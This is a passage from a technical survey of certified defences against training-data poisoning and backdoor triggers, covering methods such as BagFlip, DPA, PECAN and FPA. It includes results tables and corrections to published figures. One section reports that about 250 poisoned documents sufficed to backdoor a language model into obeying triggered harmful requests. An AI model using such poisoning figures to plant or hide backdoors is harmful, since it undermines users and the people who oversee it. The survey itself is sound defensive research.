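- o₄ has to supply the remaining 0.05, which grows to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

The total after the attack is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8. The label keeps its majority however the votes were distributed, so the prediction is certified.

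Real data has far too many outcomes to list, but many of them share a ratio. If an outcome agrees with the clean data in m more features than with the attacked data, its ratio is (ρ/γ)^m. Zhang and colleagues group outcomes by m and by the number of changed examples in the sample, which makes the number of groups manageable.

Ignoring samples with many poisoned examples, which are very rare, saves more time. With k = 150 and 0.5% of the data poisoned, leaving out samples with more than six poisoned examples lowers the bound by at most 0.0000123 and makes the calculation about 625 times faster. The shortcut never makes a certificate invalid, because the ignored outcomes count as lost votes. In the four-outcome example, ignoring o₄ would lower the bound from 0.8 to 0.55, which is still a majority.

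### BagFlip against backdoor attacks

In the comparisons with the two earlier methods, the number after "BagFlip" is ρ. MNIST-17 and MNIST-01 contain only the digits in their names. The poisoning columns give certified accuracy. Even when poisoning is "none", the attacker can still alter the test input.

| Dataset and method | Poisoning: none | Poisoning: lower rate | Poisoning: higher rate | Clean accuracy |
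|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST-17, FL_1** | | **0.5%** | **1.0%** | |
| Wang and colleagues | 36% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| BagFlip-0.95 | 81% | 60% | 0% | 97% |
| BagFlip-0.9 | 72% | 46% | 4% | 97% |
| **MNIST-01, F_1** | | **1.5%** | **3.0%** | |
| RAB | 74.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| BagFlip-0.8 | 98.4% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 99.6% |
| BagFlip-0.7 | 98.0% | 95.8% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| **CIFAR10-02, F_1** | | **0.1%** | **0.2%** | |
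| RAB | 0% | 0% | 0% | 73.3% |
| BagFlip-0.8 | 16.8% | 11.0% | 6.8% | 73.1% |
| BagFlip-0.7 | 41.0% | 34.6% | 29.2% | 71.7% |

The first comparison is unfair to the older method. Its 36% holds for one changed pixel in the test image plus one change to a training image, and one image is 1% of its 100-image training set. The 36% therefore belongs in the 1.0% column, where BagFlip has at most 4%. But if changes are counted in images instead of percentages, BagFlip is far ahead, because 0.5% of MNIST-17 is 65 images.

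The RAB comparison has the problem described earlier. RAB would need a radius of about 13.8 to cover one flipped pixel at 1.5% poisoning, but its radius cannot exceed about 4.9, even with σ = 2 and a unanimous vote of 1,000 networks. It was therefore bound to score zero at 1.5% and 3.0% poisoning.

For these tests against RAB, Zhang and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training set. A certificate that covers changes to 3% of that poisoned set does not cover the clean one. It shows that the prediction is stable under those changes, but not that training on the clean set would have given the same label.

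On full CIFAR-10, BagFlip's certified accuracy against one changed feature was zero even with no poisoning. On EMBER, the certified radius was almost zero. But the method produced useful certificates on Contagio, a smaller malware dataset with 6,000 training examples and 135 features.

Training 1,000 MNIST networks took about 16 hours on one GPU, similar to the other methods. BagFlip also needs a table that converts vote counts into certified radii. Computing the table took two hours on one processor core with the shortcut, compared with 85 hours without it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Wang and colleagues' method would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for its table on full MNIST.

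Every prediction also carries a small risk that the defender drew the wrong conclusion from the sampled votes. These risks add up, so after a fixed number of predictions the defender has to train a new set of networks to keep the stated confidence.

### How the guarantees weaken as s grows

Zhang and colleagues tested larger values of s mainly in trigger-less attacks, for which BagFlip adds no noise to the test input. With ρ = 0.8 on MNIST, certified accuracy fell steadily as s rose from 1 to 2 to 4. The curve for s = 8 almost coincided with the curve for no limit on s, where the attacker can rewrite poisoned images completely. At about 0.5% poisoning, certified accuracy was 73.94% for s = 1 and 39.21% with no limit.

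Bagging without noise gave better results than BagFlip from s = 8 upwards because the noisy copies of clean and altered images overlap too little. At ρ = 0.8, the copies of a clean image and of the same image with one changed pixel overlap by 40%, meaning that this share of the copies could have come from either image. The overlap is 21% for four changed pixels and 7% for eight. With so little overlap, the noise hides almost nothing, and BagFlip has to rely on poisoned images staying out of the samples. Bagging without noise keeps them out equally well and is more accurate.

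For small changes, the benefit of the noise outweighed the loss of accuracy. Plain bagging certified no MNIST predictions once more than 0.66% of the training data was poisoned, close to the theoretical limit of 0.69%. With s = 1, BagFlip at ρ = 0.8 certified 24.23% at 2.0% poisoning and 5.07% at 2.5%. Without poisoning, BagFlip's accuracy was 90.72%, compared with 94.54% for bagging.

Increasing s does much more harm under a backdoor attack, because sampling can leave out a poisoned training image but not the altered test input.

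If ρ = 0.8, the training set is clean and all 1,000 networks agree, the defender can still only show that the true share of networks that would agree is above about 98.2%, because the confidence level has to cover all 10,000 MNIST test images. The noise flips three chosen pixels of a clean digit to the trigger's values in 0.2³ = 0.8% of the noisy copies. When the trigger is on the digit, those pixels keep its values in 0.8³ = 51.2% of the copies. The networks could be wrong on all of these copies, since the 0.8% fits within the 1.8% that the defender can't rule out. At this noise level and with 1,000 networks, BagFlip can therefore never certify a prediction against three changed pixels at test time. For a 4×4 patch, roughly 120 million networks would have to agree.

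### Why more noise does not solve the problem

More noise makes a changed feature easier to hide, but it also makes the input harder to classify. EMBER has two labels and, in BagFlip's version, two values per feature, so the trade-off is easy to calculate. With a clean training set and one changed feature in the test program, the winning label needs a true vote share above

1 − γ/(2ρ)

| ρ | Features flipped per program, on average | Vote share needed |
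|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 118 | 97.4% |
| 0.9 | 235 | 94.4% |
| 0.8 | 470 | 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 705 | 78.6% |

The networks have to agree almost completely when there is little noise. Adding noise lowers the majority needed, but the networks then have to classify a program after hundreds of its features have changed at random. EMBER classifiers get only about 80% of programs right even when the test program has no noise, so near-unanimous votes are probably rare. In the trigger-less setting, BagFlip certified 57.36% of EMBER programs at 0.20% poisoning. The near-zero radius against backdoor attacks therefore comes from having to protect the test input as well.

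Handwritten digits tolerate noise better. A person can usually still read a black-and-white digit after a fifth of its pixels have flipped, because the strokes are thick and the background is plain.

On CIFAR10-02, lowering ρ from 0.8 to 0.7 reduced clean accuracy by 1.4 points but raised certified accuracy without poisoning from 16.8% to 41.0%. CIFAR-10 features have four levels in BagFlip, which makes each wrong value rarer and raises the vote share needed for a certificate. At ρ = 0.8 with two labels, that share is 95.8%, compared with 87.5% for features with two levels. On the full dataset, the networks also have to distinguish ten classes, and they did not agree enough on any image to certify it.

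The same trade-off applies to σ in RAB. A larger σ scales up the radius but lowers the winning label's share of the vote. Weber and colleagues found that stronger noise reduced certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones.

### Fitting the noise to each input

Cert-SSBD tries to improve this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. Qiao and colleagues took 2,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images that a backdoored network had assigned to the attacker's class, and measured how far each was from the nearest image with a different label. Most were within an L2 distance of 0.3, but many were much further away. An image close to the boundary between labels needs weak noise to keep its label, while one further away can tolerate stronger noise and so get a larger certified radius.

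The method starts with the same σ for every image. It estimates the vote shares under that noise, then adjusts σ slightly to increase the radius in RAB's formula. The defender adds the fitted noise to the training images and trains 1,000 networks, or 200 for ImageNette. At test time, the defender fits σ to the new image in the same way before taking the vote. Four example images that started at σ = 0.25 ended between 0.236 and 0.311.

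When each input has its own noise level, two nearby inputs may get different labels but overlapping certified regions, which is a contradiction. Cert-SSBD therefore stores every certified input with its label and region. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label, it takes the stored label. If only the regions overlap, Cert-SSBD shrinks the new one. A label can then depend on which input arrived first, but no such conflict occurred in the experiments.

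The guarantee is RAB's weaker one, with the trigger on both sides and a limit on the combined L2 size of the planted patterns. The proof also doesn't quite match the method. It uses a single σ for the test image and all the training images, but the method gives each image its own. With separate values σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the training images, the condition should be

√(‖δ₁‖²/σ₁² + … + ‖δ_r‖²/σ_r²) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

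Qiao and colleagues instead multiply the right-hand side of this formula by the test image's σ to get the radius. In their experiments, they adjusted the training noise in one small step and the test noise in 100 steps. If a test image has a larger σ than the poisoned training images, the stated radius is too large.

They report higher certified accuracy than RAB in most comparisons. These are the results for the one-pixel trigger, with the attacker aiming for a single label:

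| Dataset and radius | Clean inputs, RAB | Clean inputs, Cert-SSBD | Triggered inputs, RAB | Triggered inputs, Cert-SSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 55.79% | 86.53% | 42.51% | 45.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 38.30% | 46.30% | 20.05% | 21.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 16.55% | 26.10% | 8.35% | 3.50% |
| ImageNette, 0.75 | 35.42% | 45.08% | 20.30% | 26.66% |
| ImageNette, 1.0 | 14.60% | 32.10% | 8.22% | 16.58% |

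Each figure uses whichever starting noise level worked best at that radius, so a defender who has to choose one level in advance would do somewhat worse.

On MNIST, the attack seems to have worked on nearly every triggered image of a 1, even against RAB and Cert-SSBD. At radius zero, RAB scored 46.37% on triggered inputs and Cert-SSBD scored 46.29%. The percentages fit a test set of the 2,115 images of the digits 0 and 1, of which 980 are zeros. A network that labelled every triggered image 0, as the attacker wanted, would be right on 46.34% of them.

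The certificates can still be valid because the attack was probably too large for them to cover. If the networks trained on all 12,665 images of these digits, poisoning 10% of them with patterns of size 0.1 gives a combined size of about 3.6, and no certificate in this test had a radius as large as 2. Weber and colleagues avoided giving credit for such cases by counting only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network.

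A second attack, which aimed to swap the two digits, supports the same conclusion. At radius zero, RAB classified 0.19% of the triggered images correctly and Cert-SSBD 46.34%, which is exactly the share of zeros. Cert-SSBD probably labelled almost every triggered image 0, so its higher accuracy does not make it much of a defence.

The result for a BadNets patch in the corner of the image is better evidence. Cert-SSBD and RAB both classified 99.95% of those triggered images correctly, but at a radius of 1.5 Cert-SSBD certified 96.88% and RAB certified none.

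Qiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and poisons the training images closest to vulnerable test images. On inputs with the one-pixel trigger, the average certified radius rose slightly, from 0.84 under the ordinary attack to 0.90 under this one. Certified accuracy at radius zero rose much more, from 46.29% to 90.00%, so this attack fooled far fewer images. A stronger adaptive attack might do better.

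## Splitting the training examples among many models

BagFlip trains each model on a random sample of the data, so one poisoned example can end up in the training sets of many models. If the defender instead gives each training example to only one model, a poisoned example can corrupt only that model's vote. The defender can then count exactly how many votes are at risk, without adding noise or estimating vote shares.

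### One vote for each poisoned example

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a defence, usually shortened to DPA:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by the number of models, n, and use the remainder to assign the example to one of n subsets.
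3. Train one model on each subset.
4. Run all n models on the test input and return the most common label. If two labels tie, return the one that comes first in the list of labels.

The hash that assigns each example to a subset must depend only on that example. If the defender assigned examples to subsets in rotation, an attacker could insert one at the start and shift all the others into different subsets. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each subset and fix the random seed, which ensures that a model's vote can change only if its subset changes.

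Inserting or deleting one example changes one subset and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe for up to

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

insertions and deletions. The brackets mean rounding down, and the tie penalty t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Modifying an example counts as two changes, because the new version may hash to a different subset. The radius can never exceed n/2.

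Adding models raises this ceiling but leaves each model with less data. With 3,000 models on MNIST, each one trains on about 20 digits.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
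| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The median radius is the number of changes to the training set at which half of all test images are still classified correctly and certified. On CIFAR-10 it is only nine insertions or deletions, or four modified images, in a training set of 50,000.

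*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raises the radius by using each example in several models in a planned way. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs m clean examples to get an input right, then with a training set of N examples the learner can tolerate only on the order of N/m poisoned ones. If this is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

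One of Levine and Feizi's experiments suggests how much the learner matters. To defend against an attacker who can change only labels, they let every model learn general visual features from all the training images without their labels, and the median radius on CIFAR-10 rose to 392 changed labels. This version assumes that the images are clean, so it can't cover planted triggers.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that ordinary DPA covers backdoor attacks only if the trigger would fail without any poisoned training data. This is because DPA's guarantee, like RAB's, compares the predictions of models trained with and without the poisoned data on the same triggered input.

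### A test-time certificate for every vote

In PECAN, Zhang and colleagues remove this condition by checking each model against the trigger as well. They split the data and train the models as in DPA. For each test input, they run an evasion certifier on every model, and a model abstains if the certifier can't prove that its label is stable over the whole trigger set, such as F_s. Let N1 be the number of certified votes for the top label, N2 the number for the runner-up, and N3 the number of abstentions. The certified radius is

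r = ⌊(N1 − N2 − N3 − t) / 2⌋

Suppose 2,100 models give certified votes for the top label, 400 give certified votes for the runner-up and 300 abstain. If the top label would win a tie, t = 0 and

r = ⌊(2,100 − 400 − 300) / 2⌋ = 700

With 700 insertions and deletions, an attacker can corrupt at most 700 models. In the worst case, all 700 switch their votes from the top label to the runner-up, and the trigger makes the 300 abstaining models vote for the runner-up too. The top label then has 2,100 − 700 = 1,400 votes, and the runner-up has 400 + 700 + 300 = 1,400. The top label wins the tie, but one more change could reverse the result. Since each modification counts as two changes, the certificate covers 350 modified examples.

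The general proof counts votes the same way. A model that saw no poisoned data and has a certificate gives the same label before and after the attack, so the top label keeps at least N1 − r votes and the runner-up gets at most N2 + r + N3. The formula comes from requiring the first number to be at least the second plus t, then solving for r.

If the 300 abstaining models had given certified votes for the top label, the radius would have been 1,000 instead of 700. Each model that abstains because the trigger might fool it therefore reduces the radius by one poisoned example. If N1 − N2 − N3 − t is negative, PECAN gives no certificate, even for a clean training set.

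The published definition has a gap when there are more than two labels. Zhang and colleagues pick the runner-up by counting all votes, including those of abstaining models, but N2 counts only the runner-up's certified votes. Suppose 60 models give certified votes for label A, 20 predict B but abstain, and 15 give certified votes for C. The runner-up is B, with N2 = 0, so the formula gives r = (60 − 0 − 20)/2 = 20. But an attacker who moves 20 of A's votes and all 20 abstentions to C makes C win by 55 votes to 40.

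Setting N2 to the largest number of certified votes for any rival label fixes this and gives r = 12. The correction does not affect datasets with two labels, such as EMBER and CIFAR10-02. On other datasets it probably changes few results, because the same rival will usually have the most votes in both counts.

### PECAN and BagFlip with one changed feature

Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip on F_1, using CROWN-IBP to train and certify PECAN's models. PECAN certified far more predictions on CIFAR-10 and EMBER, because BagFlip could flip only 5% of features in those datasets without losing too much accuracy.

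But PECAN's certificates on these datasets cover very little poison. With n models, a certificate covers at most n/2 changes, or n/4 modified examples. The largest ensembles in this comparison had 100 models for CIFAR-10 and 400 for EMBER, so no certificate could cover more than 25 modified photographs (0.05% of the training set) or 100 modified programs (0.017%).

On MNIST, the better method depends on the amount of poisoning. Against BagFlip with its original convolutional networks, PECAN had higher certified accuracy when the share of modified images was at most 0.23% with 600 models, 0.39% with 1,200 and 0.63% with 3,000. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave BagFlip the same fully connected networks as PECAN, and PECAN with 3,000 models had higher certified accuracy at every poisoning rate. Using the same networks isolates the effect of the certification method, but it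 puts BagFlip at a disadvantage because convolutional networks usually classify images more accurately.

PECAN takes less computation than BagFlip. Training 3,000 MNIST models took 10.5 hours on one GPU, and simple arithmetic on the votes then gives the radius. BagFlip needed eight hours in this comparison just to prepare its lookup table. PECAN's certificates also hold with certainty, so the defender never has to retrain the models to maintain a confidence level.

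The evasion certifier is the bottleneck for larger networks. PECAN took 42 minutes to certify one small photograph with 100 ResNet models when it used αβ-CROWN, a more precise certifier.

### PECAN on data that someone has poisoned

Zhang and colleagues also trained on poisoned data and tested on triggered inputs. For the BadNets tests, they altered 0.2% of the training images without changing their labels, using one 8×8 patch on CIFAR10-02 and nine different 4×4 patches in various places on MNIST. PECAN's test-time check in these tests was PatchGuard++. For the XBA test on EMBER, they altered three features in 0.1% of the training programs and used CROWN-IBP as the check.

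| Dataset and defence | Attack success | Correct, triggered | Abstained, triggered | Correct, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR10-02, BadNets** | | | | |
| No defence | 95.54% | 4.46% | – | 89.74% |
| Friendly Noise | 16.74% | 83.26% | – | 86.02% |
| PatchGuard++ | 1.64% | 0.30% | 98.07% | 77.18% |
| DPA | 6.21% | 24.60% | 69.19% | 70.00% |
| PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 69.60% |
| **MNIST, BadNets** | | | | |
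| No defence | 84.93% | 15.07% | – | 92.61% |
| Friendly Noise | 11.41% | 88.59% | – | 85.33% |
| PatchGuard++ | 0.76% | 4.77% | 94.47% | 38.71% |
| DPA | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% |
| PECAN | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% |
| **EMBER, XBA** | | | | |
| No defence | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% |
| Isolation Forest | 28.74% | 71.26% | – | 94.16% |
| Friendly Noise | 58.76% | 41.24% | – | 95.09% |
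| HDBSCAN | 63.47% | 36.53% | – | 98.11% |
| MDR | 63.56% | 36.44% | – | 98.27% |
| Spectral Signatures | 67.07% | 32.93% | – | 98.11% |
| CROWN-IBP | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% | 62.04% |
| DPA | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% |

PECAN has a low attack success rate on CIFAR10-02, but it abstains 77.27% of the time. Its three figures for triggered images add up to 101%, so at least one must be a misprint. Friendly Noise, which adds noise to the training images and offers no proof, classified 83.26% of the triggered images correctly and the rest incorrectly. Which defense a user should prefer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

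The 68.35% abstention rate on EMBER is unsurprising because the certificate requires so many models to agree. The attacker modified 600 of 600,000 programs, which counts as 1,200 changes. With 3,000 models, a radius of 1,200 requires a lead of 2,400 votes, so at least 2,700 models, each trained on only about 200 programs, must give certified votes for the same label.

When Zhang and colleagues did not let PECAN abstain, it misclassified 25.47% of the triggered malware. Isolation Forest misclassified 28.74%, with a standard error of 8.71 points, so the difference between the two could be noise. Most of PECAN's advantage on EMBER therefore comes from abstaining.

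The empirical defences mostly try to delete poisoned programs from the training set, but did so poorly at this poisoning rate. Isolation Forest removed 73,961 programs, of which 146 were poisoned. MDR, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the best empirical defence on this dataset, removed 647 programs but none of the 600 poisoned ones.

PECAN classified less of the malware correctly as the trigger grew, falling from 49.44% when the trigger changed one feature to 35.27% with two and 29.46% with three. The one-feature attack was weak enough that CROWN-IBP and DPA misclassified more of the malware (17.01% and 25.15%) than the undefended network did (15.75%), while PECAN misclassified 3.82%. PECAN also resisted an attacker who used three different three-feature triggers, misclassifying 1.51% and abstaining on 61.75%.

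### Why the attack success rate is not zero

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the trigger turns a certified answer from right to wrong. This should never happen if the certified radius covers the actual poisoning, so PECAN's attack success rate on EMBER would have to be exactly zero.

The published "attack success" figures seem instead to count every wrong answer given without an abstention, including those on inputs the defence would have got wrong anyway. For every defence, attack success, accuracy and abstention add up to 100%, apart from the misprint and small rounding errors. The paper also reports a 1.14% attack success rate for PECAN on clean EMBER programs, which have no trigger.

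Because a certificate can be valid for a wrong label, the 2.19% on EMBER are probably programs that PECAN would have labeled harmless without any attack. DPA's 33.91% may also include errors that the attack didn't cause, since DPA gave certified wrong labels to 15.74% of the clean test programs.

The threshold τ is another possible reason in the image tests. PatchGuard++ raises an alert only if a disagreeing prediction has a confidence above τ. On MNIST, τ was set to 1, which no confidence can exceed, so no model abstains and PECAN's results equal DPA's. But PatchGuard++ also requires confidence above τ to issue a certificate, so no model could be certified at this setting. Zhang and colleagues therefore appear to have counted a model as certified whenever it raised no alert.

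A patch can change a model's label without an alert if the disagreeing predictions have a confidence of τ or less, and τ was 0.99 on CIFAR10-02. The 0.87% may therefore include successful attacks, which the paper does not separate from ordinary errors. Zhang and colleagues picked τ to maximise the difference between accuracy and attack success, apparently on the same test images. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not tune τ that way.

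### Joining the two guarantees through differential privacy

PECAN checks whether the trigger could fool each model and discards the votes of the models it could fool. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead measures how far the trigger and changes to the training data could each shift the vote, and combines the two numbers.

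Differential privacy is a limit on how much a small change in the input can affect the output of a randomised computation M. For every set B of possible outputs and any two neighbouring inputs X and X′, it requires

Pr[M(X) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ B] + δ

The privacy profile δ(ε) is the smallest δ that satisfies the inequality for each ε. Privacy researchers use it to show that an output reveals little about any one person. For a backdoor certificate, X is the clean training set and clean test input, X′ is any version of them the attacker may produce, and B is the set of outcomes that lead to the winning label. If this label has vote share p on clean data, the inequality implies that its share after the attack is at least e^−ε · (p − δ(ε)). With two labels, the prediction is certified if this bound exceeds one half for some ε.

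Privacy researchers know the profiles of many noisy procedures and how to combine them numerically, so a defender can analyse training and prediction separately and then combine the results.

For DPA, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Treat the vote as picking one of N subsets at random and using its model. If R subsets contain a change, the pick hits one of them with probability R/N, and the proof then assumes that anything can happen. Otherwise the model is clean, and only the change to the test input matters. If noise on the test input has the profile δ_b, the two steps together have the profile

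δ_c = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b  for every ε ≥ 0

At ε = 0, the profile is the largest possible shift in the vote share. Suppose there are 100 models, 10 changes to the training set, and enough test-time noise that the trigger can shift a clean model's votes by at most 0.2. Then δ_c = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. With two labels, a prediction with a vote share above 0.78 survives the attack. Another choice of ε may lower this threshold slightly.

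The theorem counts replacing one example as a single change. But DPA's hash can put the replacement in a different subset from the original, so one replacement can affect two models and should count as two changes, as in PECAN.

The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 add Gaussian noise to the test image and limit the trigger by L2 distance. One MNIST test allows a trigger of size 0.2, which is too small to turn even one pixel from black to white, so its certificates don't cover F_1. But the formula works with any test-time noise with a known profile, including the random removal of pixels described earlier. If each copy of a digit keeps 20 random pixels, an attacker who controls 16 pixels can influence at most 34% of the copies. If 5% of the subsets contain a change, δ_c = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.34 ≈ 0.37, and a vote share above 0.87 would give a joint certificate for F_16. The experiments did not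 test this combination, and models trained on small subsets might rarely agree that strongly when given only 20 pixels.

The framework also covers DP-SGD, a training method that picks each batch at random, limits how much any one example can move the weights, and adds Gaussian noise to every update. The defender has to sample many trained models to estimate the vote. For a radius of R, the defender also has to check R + 1 mixes of insertions and deletions.

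All the models in these experiments started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The certificates cover changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set but not to ImageNet.

### Carrying bounds through the training process

The methods so far all rely on a vote, which changes the defender's final model. In principle, a defender could instead train a single ordinary network and bound every set of weights that poisoning could produce. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) replaces each training feature with the range of values an attacker could give it and carries these ranges through every step of training, so each weight also becomes a range. At test time, it replaces the input's features with ranges too, and certifies a prediction if every network within the weight ranges gives the correct label for every input within the feature ranges.

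The ranges grow with every update, even if the true set of reachable weights is shrinking, because subtracting one range from another can only widen it. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the next update subtracts a value between −0.1 and 0.1, the new range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Lorenz and colleagues also found that training can start to diverge once the ranges contain the best weights, because the update may then be positive or negative.

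They could therefore certify predictions only against tiny changes. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, they let the attacker shift every pixel of every training and test image by up to 0.0001, and certified 60% of predictions when training from scratch. Guessing would get about 50% right. If pixels run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so an attacker who has to save the images in such a file could not make a change this small.

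Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, assume the attacker can change only a limited number of examples in each batch. For each weight, they add up the worst effects that this many examples could have, to bound the attack's effect on it. The examples that are worst for one weight are usually not the worst for another, so the bound covers attacks that nobody could carry out. The method typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. On MNIST with changed labels, it never did better than DPA, though DPA used 3,000 models.

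For a backdoor test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Even without any poisoning, the accuracy they could certify fell below 50% when the attacker could shift each test pixel by 0.009, or about two grey levels. Tighter test-time certifiers could certify higher accuracy. Both papers' backdoor tests limit the size of each change instead of the number of changed features, so they provide little evidence about F_s.

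### How much poison real attacks need

Certified radii are counts of training examples, so they can be compared with the number of poisoned examples used in attacks. The attacks in the table were not designed to use as few poisoned examples as possible, so the right-hand column does not show the minimum an attacker needs.

| Data | What a certificate can cover | Poison in a working attack |
|---|---|---|
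| MNIST | 254 modified images (DPA median) | 120 images in the BadNets test of PECAN |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 modified images (DPA median) | 500 images with a red square |
| EMBER | at most 750 modified programs (PECAN, 3,000 models) | 600 programs in the XBA test of PECAN |
| Language-model pretraining | no certificate at this scale | 250 inserted documents |

The last figure comes from the October 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In it, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. As in the pretraining result described earlier, the number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little as the clean data increased, in this case from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

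They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

A near-constant number of poisoned examples means that larger datasets don't dilute the poison, but it suits a defence like DPA. The number of models can stay the same as the dataset grows, so each one gets more data. If attackers needed a fixed percentage of the examples instead, the radius would have to grow with the dataset.

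The amount of data per model would still be a serious problem. DPA needs at least 500 models to cover 250 inserted documents, and with exactly 500, they would all have to agree. The study's 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Splitting these among 500 models leaves 520 million tokens for each. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original. DPA also needs a fixed list of labels to vote on, which open-ended text does not provide.

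Such an ensemble might resist much more poison than its certificate guarantees. The certificate assumes that one poisoned document is enough to take over a model, but in the pretraining experiments even 100 were too few. If the small models were equally hard to poison, an attacker would need more than 25,000 documents to control half of the 500 votes. The smallest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 600 million parameters, so applying their result to models with 26 million is a guess.

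## Splitting the features among many models

DPA and PECAN need most training examples to be clean, but Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a case in which none are. In a network of sensors, each feature may come from a different device, and an attacker who takes over one device can change its reading in every training example and every test input. A certificate that allows for 1% poisoned examples does not cover this attack. But the attacker still controls only one feature, which a defence can exploit.

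### One changed feature, one changed vote

Feature partition aggregation (FPA), the defence that Hammoudeh and Lowd propose, divides the training data by feature, where DPA divides it by example:

1. Divide the features into T separate groups.
2. Train one model on each group. Each model gets every training example and its label, but only the features in its own group.
3. Give each model its own features of the test input and collect the votes.
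4. Return the most common label. If two labels tie, return the one that comes first in the list.

Each feature belongs to one group, so changing it can affect only one model. This holds even if the attacker changes the feature in every training example and in the test input as well. The vote count then works as in DPA. With n₁ votes for the winner, n₂ for the runner-up and the same tie penalty t, the prediction is safe for up to

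r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

changed features.

Votes for any third label are wasted under this rule. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also use a run-off vote, which other researchers had developed for DPA. The first round picks the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

Their example has three labels and four models, each of which sees one feature. Two models vote for label 0, one for label 1 and one for label 2. An attacker who changes one feature can move a vote from label 0 to label 1, which then wins with two votes. The radius under the simple vote is therefore zero.

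Labels 0 and 1 advance to the second round of the run-off because label 1 wins its tie with label 2. The model that voted for label 2 prefers 0 to 1, so label 0 wins the second round by three votes to one. The same attack now produces only a 2–2 tie, which label 0 wins.

The attacker could also try to change which labels advance. Moving a vote from label 0 to label 2 leaves label 0 tied with label 1 for second place, and label 0 advances on the tie-break. The model that voted for label 1 prefers 0 to 2, so the second round is again a 2–2 tie and label 0 wins. No other single change works either, so the radius is one. In general, the run-off radius is the largest number of changed features that can neither push the winner out of the top two nor make it lose the second round. With only two labels, the run-off and the simple vote are identical.

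### What the radius counts

Let A_train be the set of features that differ from the clean data in at least one training example, and A_test the set that differ in the test input. FPA guarantees the prediction if

|A_train ∪ A_test| ≤ r

A feature that the attacker changes in both the training data and the test input counts once, however many training examples are poisoned. A 4×4 patch in the same corner of every poisoned digit and of the test digit uses 16 features. If the attacker places the patch in nine non-overlapping positions in the training set, the total is 9 × 16 = 144. If the positions cover the whole image, the total is 784, and no ensemble could certify any prediction.

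F_s and BagFlip limit the changes to each input separately, so they do not make this distinction. FPA lets the attacker poison every example but requires all the changes to fall within the same r features.

Moving patches are therefore a problem for FPA mainly when the attacker also changes the training data. If the training set is clean, only the features changed in the test input count, and a radius of 16 covers a 4×4 patch anywhere. If the attacker trains with a patch in one corner and uses it in another at test time, the changed features total 32, more than that radius covers.

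The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels. Every model is trained on all the labels, so one wrong label could in principle change every vote. Inserting or deleting an example could also affect every model. An XBA attacker who submits altered programs to a malware database is adding examples, so FPA's certificate can cover only the difference between training on those programs with the trigger and training on them without it.

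Hammoudeh and Lowd offer two ways to extend the guarantee to wrong labels. The defender can divide both the examples and the features among the models, or let each model see its features for all the examples but only its own share of the labels. Either way, a wrong label affects only one model, and the radius limits the total number of changed features and labels. FPA's ensembles generally have fewer than 200 models, so their radius stays below 100, which would be too small for the red-square attack on CIFAR-10, where about 450 images are mislabeled.

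### Results on images and tables

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with randomized ablation, which classifies a test input by a vote over copies of it with most features removed. Randomized ablation covers only changes to the test input. They used an improved analysis of it that gives larger radii than the original analysis. On CIFAR-10, they counted a whole pixel as one feature.

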